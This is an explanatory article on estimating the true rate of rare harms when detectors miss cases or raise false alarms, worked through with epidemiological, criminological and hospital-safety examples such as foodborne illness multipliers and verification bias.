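# Estimating the true rate of rare harms when detection misses most of them

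## What a count made with an imperfect detector measures

Epidemiologists, criminologists and people who test AI systems want to know how often some harm happens, but they have only a count of records, such as diagnoses, police reports, incident forms filled in by nurses, or AI outputs that software marked as failures. Here, *detector* means whatever turns a harm into a recorded case, since the arithmetic is the same for a blood test and a reporting duty. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) takes a similarly broad view in medicine, using "test" for any way of classifying people, including a physical examination.

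A recorded count can be far below the true number because detectors miss cases, or far above it because they raise false alarms. In *Estimating total human deaths from rabies*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the share of rabies deaths that the United States diagnosed at about 6%, which would mean about 75 deaths in 2024 rather than the 4 recorded. When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases many times over.

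### Harms, cases and rates

Before anyone can count a harm, they have to decide what qualifies as one. Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, points out that a person answering a crime survey may tick "theft" for an event that falls outside the legal definition. Two researchers with different definitions will get different rates from the same events, even if neither misses anything.

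A rate also needs a denominator, the set of cases in which the harm could have occurred. Suppose 50,000 people have 1,000,000 interactions with a product, and 100 of the interactions end in harm, each to a different person. The rate is 1 in 10,000 per interaction and 1 in 500 per person. Both figures are correct, so a report of either one needs to state its denominator.

Epidemiologists distinguish prevalence from incidence. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time, such as the share of a herd of sheep that is infected. *Incidence* is the number of new cases over a period, relative to the people or the time at risk, such as burglaries per thousand households per year. The reasoning below works for either, provided the denominator can be split into cases with the harm and cases without it.

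The *true rate* is the share of cases in which the harm occurred, whether or not anyone recorded it. The *apparent rate* is the share that the detector flagged. Two properties of the detector relate the two rates. *Sensitivity*, called recall in machine learning, is the probability that the detector flags a case in which the harm occurred. *Specificity* is the probability that it does not flag a case in which the harm did not occur.

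Habibzadeh and colleagues give a made-up example. A laboratory tries a test on 75 people who have a disease and 150 who do not. The test is positive for 70 of the 75 who have it (93% sensitivity) and negative for 135 of the 150 who do not (90% specificity). Overall, 85 of the 225 people test positive, an apparent rate of 38%, while the true rate is 33%.

Judging a detector of rare harms requires both numbers, because a single figure for "accuracy" can be misleading. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

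### From the true rate to the apparent rate

Take any number of cases and divide them by what really happened. A share equal to the true rate contains the harm, and the detector flags a fraction of those equal to its sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 minus the true rate, is harmless, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction of those equal to 1 minus its specificity. Every flag comes from one of these two groups, so adding them gives the whole:

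apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* writes the same identity in probability notation. The chance of a positive result equals the chance of a positive result given disease times the chance of disease, plus the chance of a positive result given no disease times the chance of no disease. The identity is exact, but the number of flags in any particular batch of cases will vary by chance around the value it gives.

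For a fixed detector, the apparent rate is a linear function of the true rate. When the true rate is zero, the apparent rate equals 1 − specificity, so a detector with a specificity of 0.999 still flags about 1,000 cases per million. As the true rate increases, the apparent rate changes with a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, the standard way to estimate the true rate from a count when both error rates have been measured.

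If 100 of 1,000,000 cases contain a rare harm, the true rate is 0.0001. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.30 flags, on average, 30 of those 100 cases and misses 70. Whether the resulting count is too low or too high depends on how many of the other 999,900 cases the detector wrongly flags.

### When somebody checks every flag

Suppose reviewers examine each flag and throw out the false ones. What remains is a *verified count*, and in the example it is 30. The second half of the identity has dropped out, leaving

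verified rate = sensitivity × true rate

The count is too low by a factor of 1/0.30, or about 3.3. This factor is called the *multiplier*, and multiplying a verified count by it gives an estimate of the true number. Checking doesn't recover the 70 missed cases, because reviewers look only at flagged cases. If they wrongly dismiss some of the real harms among those, the count falls further.

The short formula is sometimes used even when nobody has checked the positive results. *How sure are you?*, which presents a web tool for pathogen testing in bighorn sheep, defines apparent prevalence as true prevalence times the probability of detection. It leaves out false positives because rigorous figures on the tests' specificity were lacking. Assuming there are none may be reasonable for those tests, but it is risky when an infection is rare.

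Criminologists have worried about the undercount for two centuries. They call the missing part the *dark figure*, which Haverkamp defines as offences that people committed but that never came to the attention of the police or the courts. Writers usually credit the idea to the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831; Quetelet, 1984), he observed that the statistics covered only the crimes "known and judged" out of an unknown total. He credited the Swiss writer Alphonse de Candolle with noticing the difficulty the year before. Ledebur (2021), in *Knowledge of the unknown*, finds that German investigators pursuing itinerant thieves and vagabonds were already aware of it around 1800. Haverkamp traces the German term *Dunkelziffer* to a 1908 book by Shigema Oba and says it followed the English term.

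Crimes known and judged are something close to a verified count, since a court has looked at each one, and the ratio that troubled Quetelet is what would now go by the name of sensitivity. He thought that all existing crime statistics would be worthless unless this ratio stayed nearly constant. He did not think it was the same for every offence. For murder in a well-policed society he put it close to one, since people do not vanish unnoticed; for theft he thought it could be very low, because victims overlook the loss or do not care to complain. (Haverkamp, citing his *Social Physics*, has him assuming little difference between registered and unregistered crime across all offences, which is cruder than what he wrote in 1831.)

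His evidence for a constant ratio was the regularity of the French figures. Every year 7,000 to 7,300 people came before the criminal tribunals, and the courts convicted about 61 in every 100. This is weak support, because a recorded number is the true number multiplied by the sensitivity, and the product can stay steady while both factors change. If the courts could try only about 7,000 defendants a year, the figures would be just as regular even if the amount of crime varied. According to Haverkamp, the constant ratio nonetheless remained the accepted view until research in the mid-20th century overturned it.

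### When nobody checks

If the same detector runs on the million cases without reviewers, then even with a specificity of 0.999 it wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless cases. There are 999,900 harmless cases, so it adds about 1,000 false flags to the 30 real ones. The total is about 1,030, roughly ten times the true count of 100, even though the detector misses 70% of the harms.

The share of flags that are real, which epidemiologists call the *positive predictive value*, is 30 in 1,030, or about 3%. If the harm doubled to 200 cases, the expected count would rise only from 1,030 to 1,060. The number of false flags varies by about that much from one batch of a million to the next by chance alone.

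Between the undercount of 30 and the overcount of 1,030 there must be a specificity at which the raw count comes out right. It does so when false flags equal misses:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

False alarms balance the 70 misses if the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 14,000 of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is a specificity of roughly 0.99993.

| Specificity | Real harms flagged | False flags | Raw count | Raw count ÷ true number |
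|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or every flag checked) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.99999 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 0.99993 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 9,999 | 10,029 | 100 |

In the row with the correct total, 70 of the 100 flagged cases are the wrong ones, so the list is no use to anyone who wants to help the victims or find the causes. The total is also correct only for that number of harms. If there were 200, the same detector would flag about 130 cases.

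One can also hold the detector fixed and ask at which true rate it breaks even. Rearranging the equation gives

break-even true rate = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.999, the raw count matches the true number of harms when the true rate is about 0.14%, or 1,430 harms in a million cases. Above that rate the raw count is too low, and below it too high. The rarer the harm, the more an unchecked count overstates it. In a made-up example from Habibzadeh and colleagues, the test overstates the disease only slightly when a third of the people have it. In their simulation, where a fifth of the population is ill, the apparent rate averages 27% against a true 20%. If the same test were applied to a harm that affects 1 case in 10,000, it would flag about 10% of all cases, a thousandfold overcount.

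*Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* shows the same effect in a more realistic setting, a simulated panel that tests for many subtypes of one infection at once, with 80% sensitivity and 99.75% specificity for each. By the formula above, the apparent prevalence of a subtype equals its true prevalence when the true prevalence is about 1.2%. True prevalence in the simulation ranged from zero to 3.8%, and the apparent prevalence was too high for most subtypes, with the worst inflation among the rarest.

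For more common conditions, the observed rate is often lower than the true rate. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an example from Poland, where 16.5% of samples tested positive for a tapeworm and the corrected estimate was 18.6%. *Genetic parameters for somatic cell score according to udder infection status* notes, for bacterial tests on sheep's milk, that imperfect sensitivity alone makes the observed figure too low and imperfect specificity alone makes it too high. When both are imperfect, the direction of the error depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the true rate.

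The true number of harms cannot be lower than a verified count, as long as the reviewers judged correctly and nobody entered the same harm twice. People who work with crime reports or diagnoses tend to say that the true figure must be higher, but a detector's low sensitivity is no evidence that its raw count is too low. In this example, multiplying the 1,030 unchecked flags by 3.3 to allow for missed cases gives about 3,400 harms, when there were 100. Reviewers need to check only those 1,030 cases out of a million to establish a reliable minimum of 30.

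### Why rarity hides the sensitivity

To turn that minimum into an estimate, one needs the detector's sensitivity, which is harder to measure. The obvious method is to take cases whose true status has been established by a more accurate procedure, called a *reference standard*, and see how many of the harmful ones the detector flags. Only the harmful cases help, and there are very few of them when the harm is rare. In a random sample of 10,000 cases from the running example, reviewers would find one harm on average, and there is a 37% chance that they would find none.

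Past coronavirus infection is much more common than the harms in the running example. When researchers in Andorra tested 70,389 people for it, the sensitivity of their test came from a validation study with 48 infected people. Habibzadeh and colleagues report it as 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 96%. To expect 48 harms in a random sample from the running example, reviewers would have to apply the reference standard to 480,000 cases, nearly half of all cases.

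In practice they settle for fewer. Suppose they find 10 harms, of which the detector had flagged 3. The estimate of 0.30 happens to be right, but its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The multiplier could then be anything from 1.5 to 15, and the verified count of 30 could represent anywhere from 46 to 450 harms. Kim and colleagues' interval for the share of deaths diagnosed is wide for the same reason. It runs from 2.4% to 21.1% because only three infected organ and tissue donors were identified in the United States.

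The known harms in old records are cases that some detector has already caught, so they may well be easier to detect than most. If so, a sensitivity measured on them will be too high, and the multiplier based on it will be too low.

Harmless cases, by contrast, are plentiful, but validation studies often use too few of them to estimate specificity precisely. The Andorran study tested 48 uninfected people and got no false positives, so its estimated specificity was 100%, with an interval extending down to 95%. At 95%, false positives would account for almost half of the 9.7% of people who tested positive. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, a specificity of 0.999 would produce a tenfold overcount and 0.99993 would produce a correct total, and 48 tests without a false positive can barely distinguish the two.

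## Tracing where cases drop out before they are counted

Measuring a detector's overall sensitivity to a rare harm is hard, but one can often work it out by estimating each step separately. A case enters most official statistics only if several people act in turn. For example, few people in a household survey will have had salmonella recently, but many will have had diarrhoea, and they can say whether they saw a doctor and whether they gave a stool sample.

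### From the event to the record

For an infection to be counted, the infected person has to notice that something is wrong and seek help. A doctor then has to order a test, the test has to find the infection, and the laboratory or clinic has to report the result to the health authority. Some cases drop out at every step. Epidemiologists draw this as a *surveillance pyramid*, with all infections at the base and the national figure at the tip. The pyramid also applies to crime, where unnoticed and unreported thefts drop out at the first two steps.

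*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) sets out the names that a European project on the burden of infectious disease gave to these losses. *Under-ascertainment* is the loss of infected people who never seek care, because they have no symptoms or expect a mild illness to pass. *Under-reporting* is the loss of people who seek care but never reach the statistics. It includes *under-diagnosis*, where nobody identifies the infection correctly, and *under-notification*, where a correct diagnosis never reaches the health authority.

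Other researchers divide the reporting chain at different points. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), counts ill people who stay at home under "underdiagnosis" and keeps "underreporting" for confirmed illnesses that never reach a health department. Its underdiagnosis multipliers therefore look much larger than those that follow the European definition.

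| Step | How a case drops out | European term | CDC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices | No symptoms | Under-ascertainment | None (the estimates cover illnesses only) |
| The person seeks care | Stays at home | Under-ascertainment | Underdiagnosis |
| The doctor orders a test | No sample | Under-diagnosis | Underdiagnosis |
| The test finds the infection | False negative | Under-diagnosis | Underdiagnosis |
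| The laboratory reports it | Result never sent | Under-notification | Underreporting |

The people who run the surveillance should help draw the chain for a new system. In *Facility-based disease surveillance and Bayesian hierarchical modeling to estimate endemic typhoid fever*, Cutting, Simmons and colleagues (2022) looked for typhoid among feverish patients at two Tanzanian hospitals. Staff enrolled patients only from Monday to Friday, which calls for multiplying the count by 7/5, or 1.4. They enrolled 43% of the eligible patients, and blood culture detects only about 61% of typhoid cases. Other patients went to hospitals outside the study. A generic diagram would omit most of these losses.

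### Multiplying through the chain

If researchers measure the probability of getting through each link among the cases that got through the link before it, they can multiply these probabilities to get the probability that a case gets through the whole chain. This is the system's sensitivity, and the multiplier is 1 divided by it.

In an example from Gibbons and colleagues, a health authority has 1,000 reported cases. The system reports 55% of the infected people who seek care, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 90% of infections cause symptoms. Working backwards from the record:

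1,000 ÷ 0.55 = 1,818 infected people who sought care

1,818 ÷ 0.60 = 3,030 people with symptoms

3,030 ÷ 0.90 = 3,367 infections

The sensitivity is 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.297, so the multiplier is about 3.37. The multiplier for estimating how many people fell ill leaves out the final factor of 0.90 and is about 3.03.

The published version rounds the three factors to 1.8, 1.7 and 1.1 and gets 1,800, 3,000 (rounded again from 3,060) and 3,300. It also gives a one-step multiplier of 3.4, which would make the total 3,400. The 3,300 is 2% too low and the 3,400 is 1% too high. These errors hardly matter here, but there is no reason to round before the final total.

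### Foodborne illness in the United States

Scallan Walter and colleagues applied this method to the main causes of food poisoning, as of about 2019. For *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, they started with data from FoodNet, a network of ten sites covering about 15% of the US population, whose staff actively collect laboratory results. Scaling these data up to the whole country gives 72,218 confirmed illnesses a year. The researchers assumed that FoodNet misses no confirmed illness, so their multiplier for underreporting is 1.

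*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* uses a multiplier of 52.8 for underdiagnosis, based on a 2018–2019 survey that asked people with recent diarrhoea whether they had sought care and given a stool sample. An appendix describes two statistical models, fitted to the answers, that predict both probabilities for each patient recorded by FoodNet from age, sex, ethnicity, fever and bloody diarrhoea. A patient with a predicted 20% chance of seeking care, and a 20% chance of then giving a sample, would count as 5 × 5 = 25 illnesses.

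The laboratory steps add much less. Nearly all laboratories test for *Campylobacter*, and the researchers assumed that the newer tests, mostly DNA-based, miss nothing. For older culture tests, the inputs in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* imply a factor of at most 1.7. Most of the 52.8 therefore comes from people who stay at home or see a doctor without giving a sample.

Multiplying 72,218 by 52.8 gives about 3.8 million illnesses. The published figure, the mean of 10,000 simulated products, is slightly higher at 4.0 million. The researchers then took off the 19% that people caught abroad and kept the 57% of the remainder that a panel of experts attributed to food. That leaves 1.87 million, with a 90% credible interval from 696,000 to 3.76 million. (A credible interval is the range in which the true value lies with the stated probability, if the model and its inputs are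 right.)

Six pathogens together cause an estimated 9.9 million domestically acquired foodborne illnesses a year, with a 90% interval from 5.9 to 15.4 million. More than half of these illnesses are norovirus, and that part of the estimate is less certain than it looks. It depends on a survey estimate that 10% of people with a short stomach illness see a doctor, and on the experts' estimate that food transmits 19% of norovirus cases, with a range of 8% to 33%.

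The multiplier for invasive *Listeria*, an infection of the blood or of the fluid around the brain, is only 1.7. The most likely values for the links are that 90% of patients seek care, all of those give a sample, 97% of samples are tested for *Listeria*, and a blood culture detects 71% of the infections tested. Multiplying these gives 0.62, which implies a multiplier of 1.6, and averaging over the uncertainty in the links raises it slightly. The 90% is an assumption, though a plausible one for such a serious illness.

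None of these chains allows for false positives. Scallan Walter and colleagues reasoned that the people tested were ill enough to seek care, so whatever pathogen the laboratory found was probably the cause. If some of the *Campylobacter* results were false positives, each one would add about 50 nonexistent illnesses to the estimate.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the total

Small uncertainties about single links grow quickly when multiplied together. In a made-up chain of five links, each with a probability of 0.5, give or take 0.1, the central multiplier is 32. It falls to 13 if every link is really 0.6 and rises to 98 if every link is 0.4. But five independent estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the range of 13 to 98 exaggerates the uncertainty, and simulation gives a fairer one.

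Hall, Yohannes and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, traced where cases drop out before they are counted in Australia. A case is counted only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders a stool test, the laboratory identifies the bacterium, and the laboratory notifies the authorities. Because sicker people are more likely to see a doctor and have a test ordered, the researchers divided cases into six groups by how long the diarrhoea lasted and whether there was blood in the stool.

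For *Salmonella*, the probability at the laboratory step was 0.98, and notification was assumed to be complete. A patient with blood in the stool who was ill for five days or more had a probability of 0.67 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.56 of entering the statistics, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. For a patient with no blood in the stool who was ill for one or two days, the probability was 0.10 × 0.07 × 0.98, or about 0.007, and the published multiplier is 143.

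The simulation drew a random value for each uncertain link from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a spread that matched the estimate's uncertainty. It multiplied these values, took the reciprocal of the product, and combined the results for the six groups in the proportions found among reported cases, which it also drew at random. It repeated this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the credible interval.

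| Infection | Multiplier | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | 7 | 4 to 16 |
| *Campylobacter* | 10 | 7 to 22 |
| Shiga toxin–producing *E. coli* | 8 | 3 to 75 |

All three intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it, because lowering a small divisor changes the result more than raising it by the same amount. For a short illness without blood, the probability of a stool test was about 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. The reciprocal is therefore about 14, with an interval from 8 to 50. The *E. coli* interval is the widest, and the severity estimate for those infections came from a study of 34 patients.

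Hall and colleagues also simulated the yearly notifications. Multiplying by these gave about 50,000 *Salmonella* infections a year, with an interval from 28,000 to 119,000. Notifications averaged 7,157 with a standard deviation of 651, so nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the chain.

A simulation's intervals reflect only the uncertainty that researchers enter into it. The Australian researchers had no formal study of whether laboratories reported every positive result, so they relied on discussions with state epidemiologists and set the probability of reporting to exactly 1. If laboratories reported only 80% of positive results, every multiplier would be a quarter higher, and the intervals don't account for that possibility.

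They compared their results with a separate study in Melbourne that followed a group of people and tested their stools. That study implied multipliers of 12.6 for *Salmonella* and 9.3 for *Campylobacter*, both inside the simulated intervals. The *Salmonella* comparison is a weak test, though, because the Melbourne study found only nine cases.

### How multipliers go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the links is safe only if each probability describes the cases that reach that link. Suppose half of all cases are severe and half are mild. Of the severe cases, 80% see a doctor, and doctors test 80% of those they see. For mild cases, both figures are 20%. The system then records 64% of severe cases and 4% of mild ones, or 34% overall, so the true count is 2.9 times the recorded count. A researcher who asks doctors how often they would test a typical case of each kind, and averages the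 answers, will put the testing probability at 50%. Since half of all cases see a doctor, the researcher will estimate that 25% of cases are recorded and use a multiplier of 4. This multiplier is too high because most patients who see a doctor are severe cases, which raises the share of patients tested to 68%.

One sign of this problem is that both probabilities rise together when researchers split the cases by severity. Another is that the chain gives a much larger total than a direct count in the community. For salmonella in the United Kingdom, Gibbons and colleagues list a multiplier of 40 from a step-by-step reconstruction, against 3.2 and 4.7 from two studies that followed people in the community. The 95% intervals for those two studies reach only 12 and 18. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that reconstructions may count some cases twice. Links that depend on each other would also inflate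 the estimate.

A third British community study is under way. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Understanding the true burden of infectious intestinal disease in the UK* (2025), more than 8,000 volunteers were reporting their symptoms through an app, and laboratories had analysed over 3,000 stool samples. One of the study's aims, according to the University of Oxford's *iiD3* page, is to recalibrate the surveillance figures for each pathogen.

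Severity also causes problems when a multiplier comes from milder or more serious cases than those it is applied to. In the Australian telephone survey, 374 people had had diarrhoea, 75 of them saw a doctor and 15 had a stool test ordered. Applying these raw proportions to *Salmonella* gives a multiplier of about 25, more than three times the severity-adjusted 7, because salmonella is usually worse than the average upset stomach. But the adjusted estimate depends heavily on a few reported cases. Of every 100 reported *Salmonella* cases, only 2 were short illnesses without blood, and those 2 represent about 283 of the estimated 695 infections in the community.

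The American figures show how large the error can be when a multiplier for all illnesses is applied to a count of severe ones. Of the confirmed *Campylobacter* patients, 22% went to hospital, about 16,000 people. Multiplying that count by the general multiplier of 52.8 would give some 840,000 hospitalizations a year. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter and colleagues instead used a multiplier of 1.7, based on how often hospitals take stool samples from such patients, and estimated about 28,000. On these estimates, 0.7% of all people with the illness go to hospital, compared with 22% of confirmed patients. This gap suggests that severe cases are much more likely than mild ones to make it through each step from illness to being counted.

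Researchers often borrow a multiplier because they have none of their own. *Clostridium perfringens*, another cause of food poisoning, is recorded in US statistics only when it causes outbreaks, at about 811 cases a year. To allow for cases outside recorded outbreaks, the CDC researchers multiplied this number by 28.9, a factor they took from other pathogens whose individual ratios ran from 7 to 297. They then multiplied by 38.1, the underdiagnosis figure for *Salmonella*. The result is a very uncertain estimate of 889,000 illnesses, with a 90% interval from 19,300 to 3.1 million.

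Borrowing a multiplier from another country can be worse. The salmonella multipliers that Gibbons and colleagues collected for European countries, mostly from studies of returning travellers, range from 0.4 to 2,083. Some of that spread comes from the methods, since two traveller studies give 378 and 2,083 for Portugal alone. A multiplier below 1 suggests an error, because it would mean that the authorities had recorded more cases than occurred.

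Survey values also go out of date. An older US multiplier of 39 for salmonella relied on a 1996 survey in which 12% of people with diarrhoea saw a doctor. Hall and colleagues noted that the share was about 20% in later surveys, which would reduce the multiplier to around 25. (Scaling 39 by 12/20 gives 23.) In the Tanzanian study, the researchers had to use a 2011 survey of where people seek care for patients from 2007–08. They estimated 61.5 typhoid cases per 100,000 people for those years, with an interval from 14.9 to 181.9.

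Replacing an outdated link makes the corrected total jump, with no matching jump in the records. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011), the CDC's previous estimate, used a *Campylobacter* multiplier of 30.3 and arrived at 845,000 foodborne cases. The newer figure is 2.2 times as high, which could be misread as the disease more than doubling, but the change of multiplier alone accounts for a factor of 1.7.

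The last common mistake is to use one multiplier for all ages. For Q fever, a bacterial infection, *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* (van Lier, McDonald and colleagues, 2016) puts the most likely multiplier at about 1.6 for children under 15 and about 5 for everyone older. If the authorities record 100 children and 100 adults, the corrected total is about 660, the same as with a single multiplier of 3.3. If next year's 200 cases are 20 children and 180 adults, the separate multipliers give more than 900, while the single one still gives 660. The single multiplier also leaves the recorded age distribution unchanged, so children appear to make up half of the first year's infections instead of about a quarter. Researchers could detect the mistake by comparing the ages in the records with those in a community survey or a survey of antibodies in blood, but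 few have published the multipliers needed to fix it. Gibbons and colleagues, reviewing studies of salmonella and *Campylobacter*, found only one that gave separate multipliers by age.

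## Measuring how many cases a detector misses

Breaking a detector into steps makes its sensitivity easier to work out, but researchers still have to measure each step. They have four main ways to do this. They can apply a reference standard to a random sample of cases, check everything the detector flagged plus a sample of the rest, plant known cases and count how many the detector finds, or compare two imperfect detectors using a statistical model.

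### Applying a reference standard to a random sample

The most direct way to measure a detector's sensitivity is to take a random sample of all cases, flagged or not. Reviewers apply the reference standard to each case, ideally without knowing whether the detector flagged it. The sensitivity is the share of the harms they find that the detector had flagged.

Measuring a rare harm this way would take an enormous sample, but harm from hospital care is common enough for a smaller one to work. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, compares hospitals' own incident reports with a review of medical records. Nearly one million patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, left hospital in October 2008. The investigators drew 785 of them at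 random and dropped five whose hospitals were under investigation.

In the record review, coders and nurses first looked for signs of trouble, such as a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission, or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the records of the 420 cases with at least one such sign. They found 302 harmful events, of which 128 were serious and 174 needed treatment but did no lasting harm. The investigators sent each hospital a description of its events and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured them. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of these, or 14%. If the events were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 18%.

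A sensitivity of 14% implies a multiplier of about 7, but that is an average over kinds of harm that staff reported at very different rates. They had reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Multiplying the reported falls by 7 would add six falls that never happened for each real one. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no significant difference in reporting between serious and temporary harm, and staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. Statistics on food poisoning, by contrast, mostly miss the mild cases.

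Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to what staff thought reports were for. They thought staff had not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of kinds that staff usually reported, but had not reported these times. An earlier study by the same office, in two counties, found an even lower capture rate. Hospitals there apparently had no incident report for 112 of 120 events, according to ACDIS's *OIG identifies nurse/physician medical record review as most effective way*, a summary by an association of clinical records specialists.

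The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the national comparison for patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), counts 299 harmful events among 770 patients. Hospitals responded about 266 of these events and had captured 94 (35%). They had definitely not captured 49%, and the investigators could not tell for the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate for these 266 events is therefore between 35% and 51%.

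In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS Office of Inspector General compares the 49% of events missed with the 86% missed ten years earlier and sees signs of improvement. Some of the change may come from a broader definition of capture, because the first study covered incident reporting systems and the later one includes events in "incident reporting or other surveillance systems".

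State regulators learn of far fewer events than hospitals do. Of the 293 events from 2008, state rules required hospitals to report 35, and hospitals reported 3 to state systems. Of the events that hospitals captured in 2018, state rules required them to report 8, and they reported 1.

### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

When a harm is rare, reviewers can save work by checking every flagged case but only a random sample of the unflagged ones. They then weight each miss they find by the number of unflagged cases that each sampled case represents.

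In the running example, at a specificity of 0.999, the detector catches 30 harms among its 1,030 flags and misses the other 70, which are among the 998,970 unflagged cases. A random review of 10,000 unflagged cases would find 0.7 misses on average, and about half the time it would find none. Each reviewed case represents about 100 unflagged cases, so no possible result gives an estimate near the true sensitivity of 30%. Finding no misses gives an estimate of 100%, finding one gives 23%, and finding two gives 13%.

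To find ten misses on average, they would have to review about 143,000 unflagged cases. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Even if they found ten, the 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from about 19% to 47%.

Reviewers who have too many flags to check can sample those as well, but this adds uncertainty. Kegler derived a formula for the added uncertainty in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition* (2005), prompted by a US system that finds brain injuries by searching hospital records for diagnosis codes. In simulations where reviewers checked a tenth of the flags and 70% of all flags were real, 95% intervals that ignored the sampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time. In the running example, where the verified count is 30, the formula gives an increase in that count's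 standard deviation from about 5 to 17 if reviewers check only a tenth of the 1,030 flags.

### Reviewing the most suspicious cases first

Kegler also notes that measuring sensitivity for an uncommon condition may take a very large sample of records unless some other marker narrows the search. Many automated detectors supply such a marker, because they compute a score for each case and flag those above a threshold. Reviewers can then concentrate on unflagged cases that scored just below it. Suppose the 70 misses in the running example are spread like this, and the reviewers divide their 10,000 reviews accordingly:

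| Score of unflagged cases | Cases | Misses | Reviewed | Misses found, on average | Cases represented by each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Low | 898,970 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 899 |

The same effort now finds about 21 misses instead of 0.7. The estimate for the high-scoring group will be quite precise, and that group contains more than half of all the misses.

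The review gives almost no information about the low-scoring group, though. If that group held 100 misses instead of 10, the detector's sensitivity would be 16%, but there would still be a 90% chance that the 1,000 reviews found none of them. Harms end up in that group when they are of a kind the detector's designers never thought of. Complaints from the people affected, or a detector that works on a different principle, are more likely to reveal them than further reviews guided by the same score.

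### Verification bias

If reviewers check flagged cases more thoroughly than unflagged ones and calculate sensitivity from the checked cases alone, the result is too high. This error, known as *verification bias*, is common in medicine, where doctors may order a biopsy after a positive test but rarely after a negative one.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). They took the share of checked cases that had the disease, separately for positive and negative tests, and applied each share to all the cases with that test result. Here is the calculation for the running example, if reviewers check every flag and one in seven of the other cases:

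| | All cases | Checked | Harms found | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,030 | 1,030 | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 998,970 | 142,710 | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 143,740 | 40 | 100 |

The detector flagged 30 of the 40 harms among the checked cases, an apparent sensitivity of 75%. The corrected sensitivity is 30 of 100, or 30%. The bias lowers apparent specificity, because false flags are overrepresented among the checked cases. The uncorrected specificity is 99.3%, while the true value is 99.9%.

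The correction assumes that, among cases with the same detector result, whether a case was checked did not depend on whether it was harmful. Suppose the reviewers had picked unflagged cases that looked suspicious to them and found 20 misses instead of 10. Multiplying by seven would give 140 misses and a sensitivity of 18%, which is too low. If they recorded what made a case look suspicious, they can repeat the calculation within each level of suspicion. If nobody checked any unflagged cases, the uncorrected sensitivity is 100% because no misses could be found, and no correction is possible.

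### Planting known cases

Researchers who plant cases do not have to search for rare real ones. If they plant 100 harms and the detector flags 30, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 21% to 40%. That is narrower than the interval from reviewing 143,000 unflagged cases, but it applies to real harms only if the planted ones resemble them.

Biologists use this design at wind farms, where they search the ground under turbines for dead bats and birds. In a *searcher-efficiency trial*, somebody places marked carcasses at random spots before a routine search, without telling the searchers. Afterwards the same person checks whether the missed carcasses are still there, since a fox may have taken some. Separate trials measure how long carcasses last before scavengers remove them. If half last until the next search and searchers find 40% of those, the search detects 20% of the animals killed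 in the searched area. Finding no carcasses would then be weak evidence that no animals died there.

Arnett (2006), in *A Preliminary Evaluation on the Use of Dogs to Recover Bat Fatalities at Wind Energy Facilities*, compared how well people and trained dogs found planted bats at two wind farms. People found 42% of the bats at the West Virginia site and 14% at the Pennsylvania site, while dogs found 71% and 81%. People did worse where the vegetation was tall or dense, but the dogs remained effective. Multiplying the human searchers' count by 2.4 would correct for missed bats at the first site, but at the second it would give only a third of the true number of deaths.

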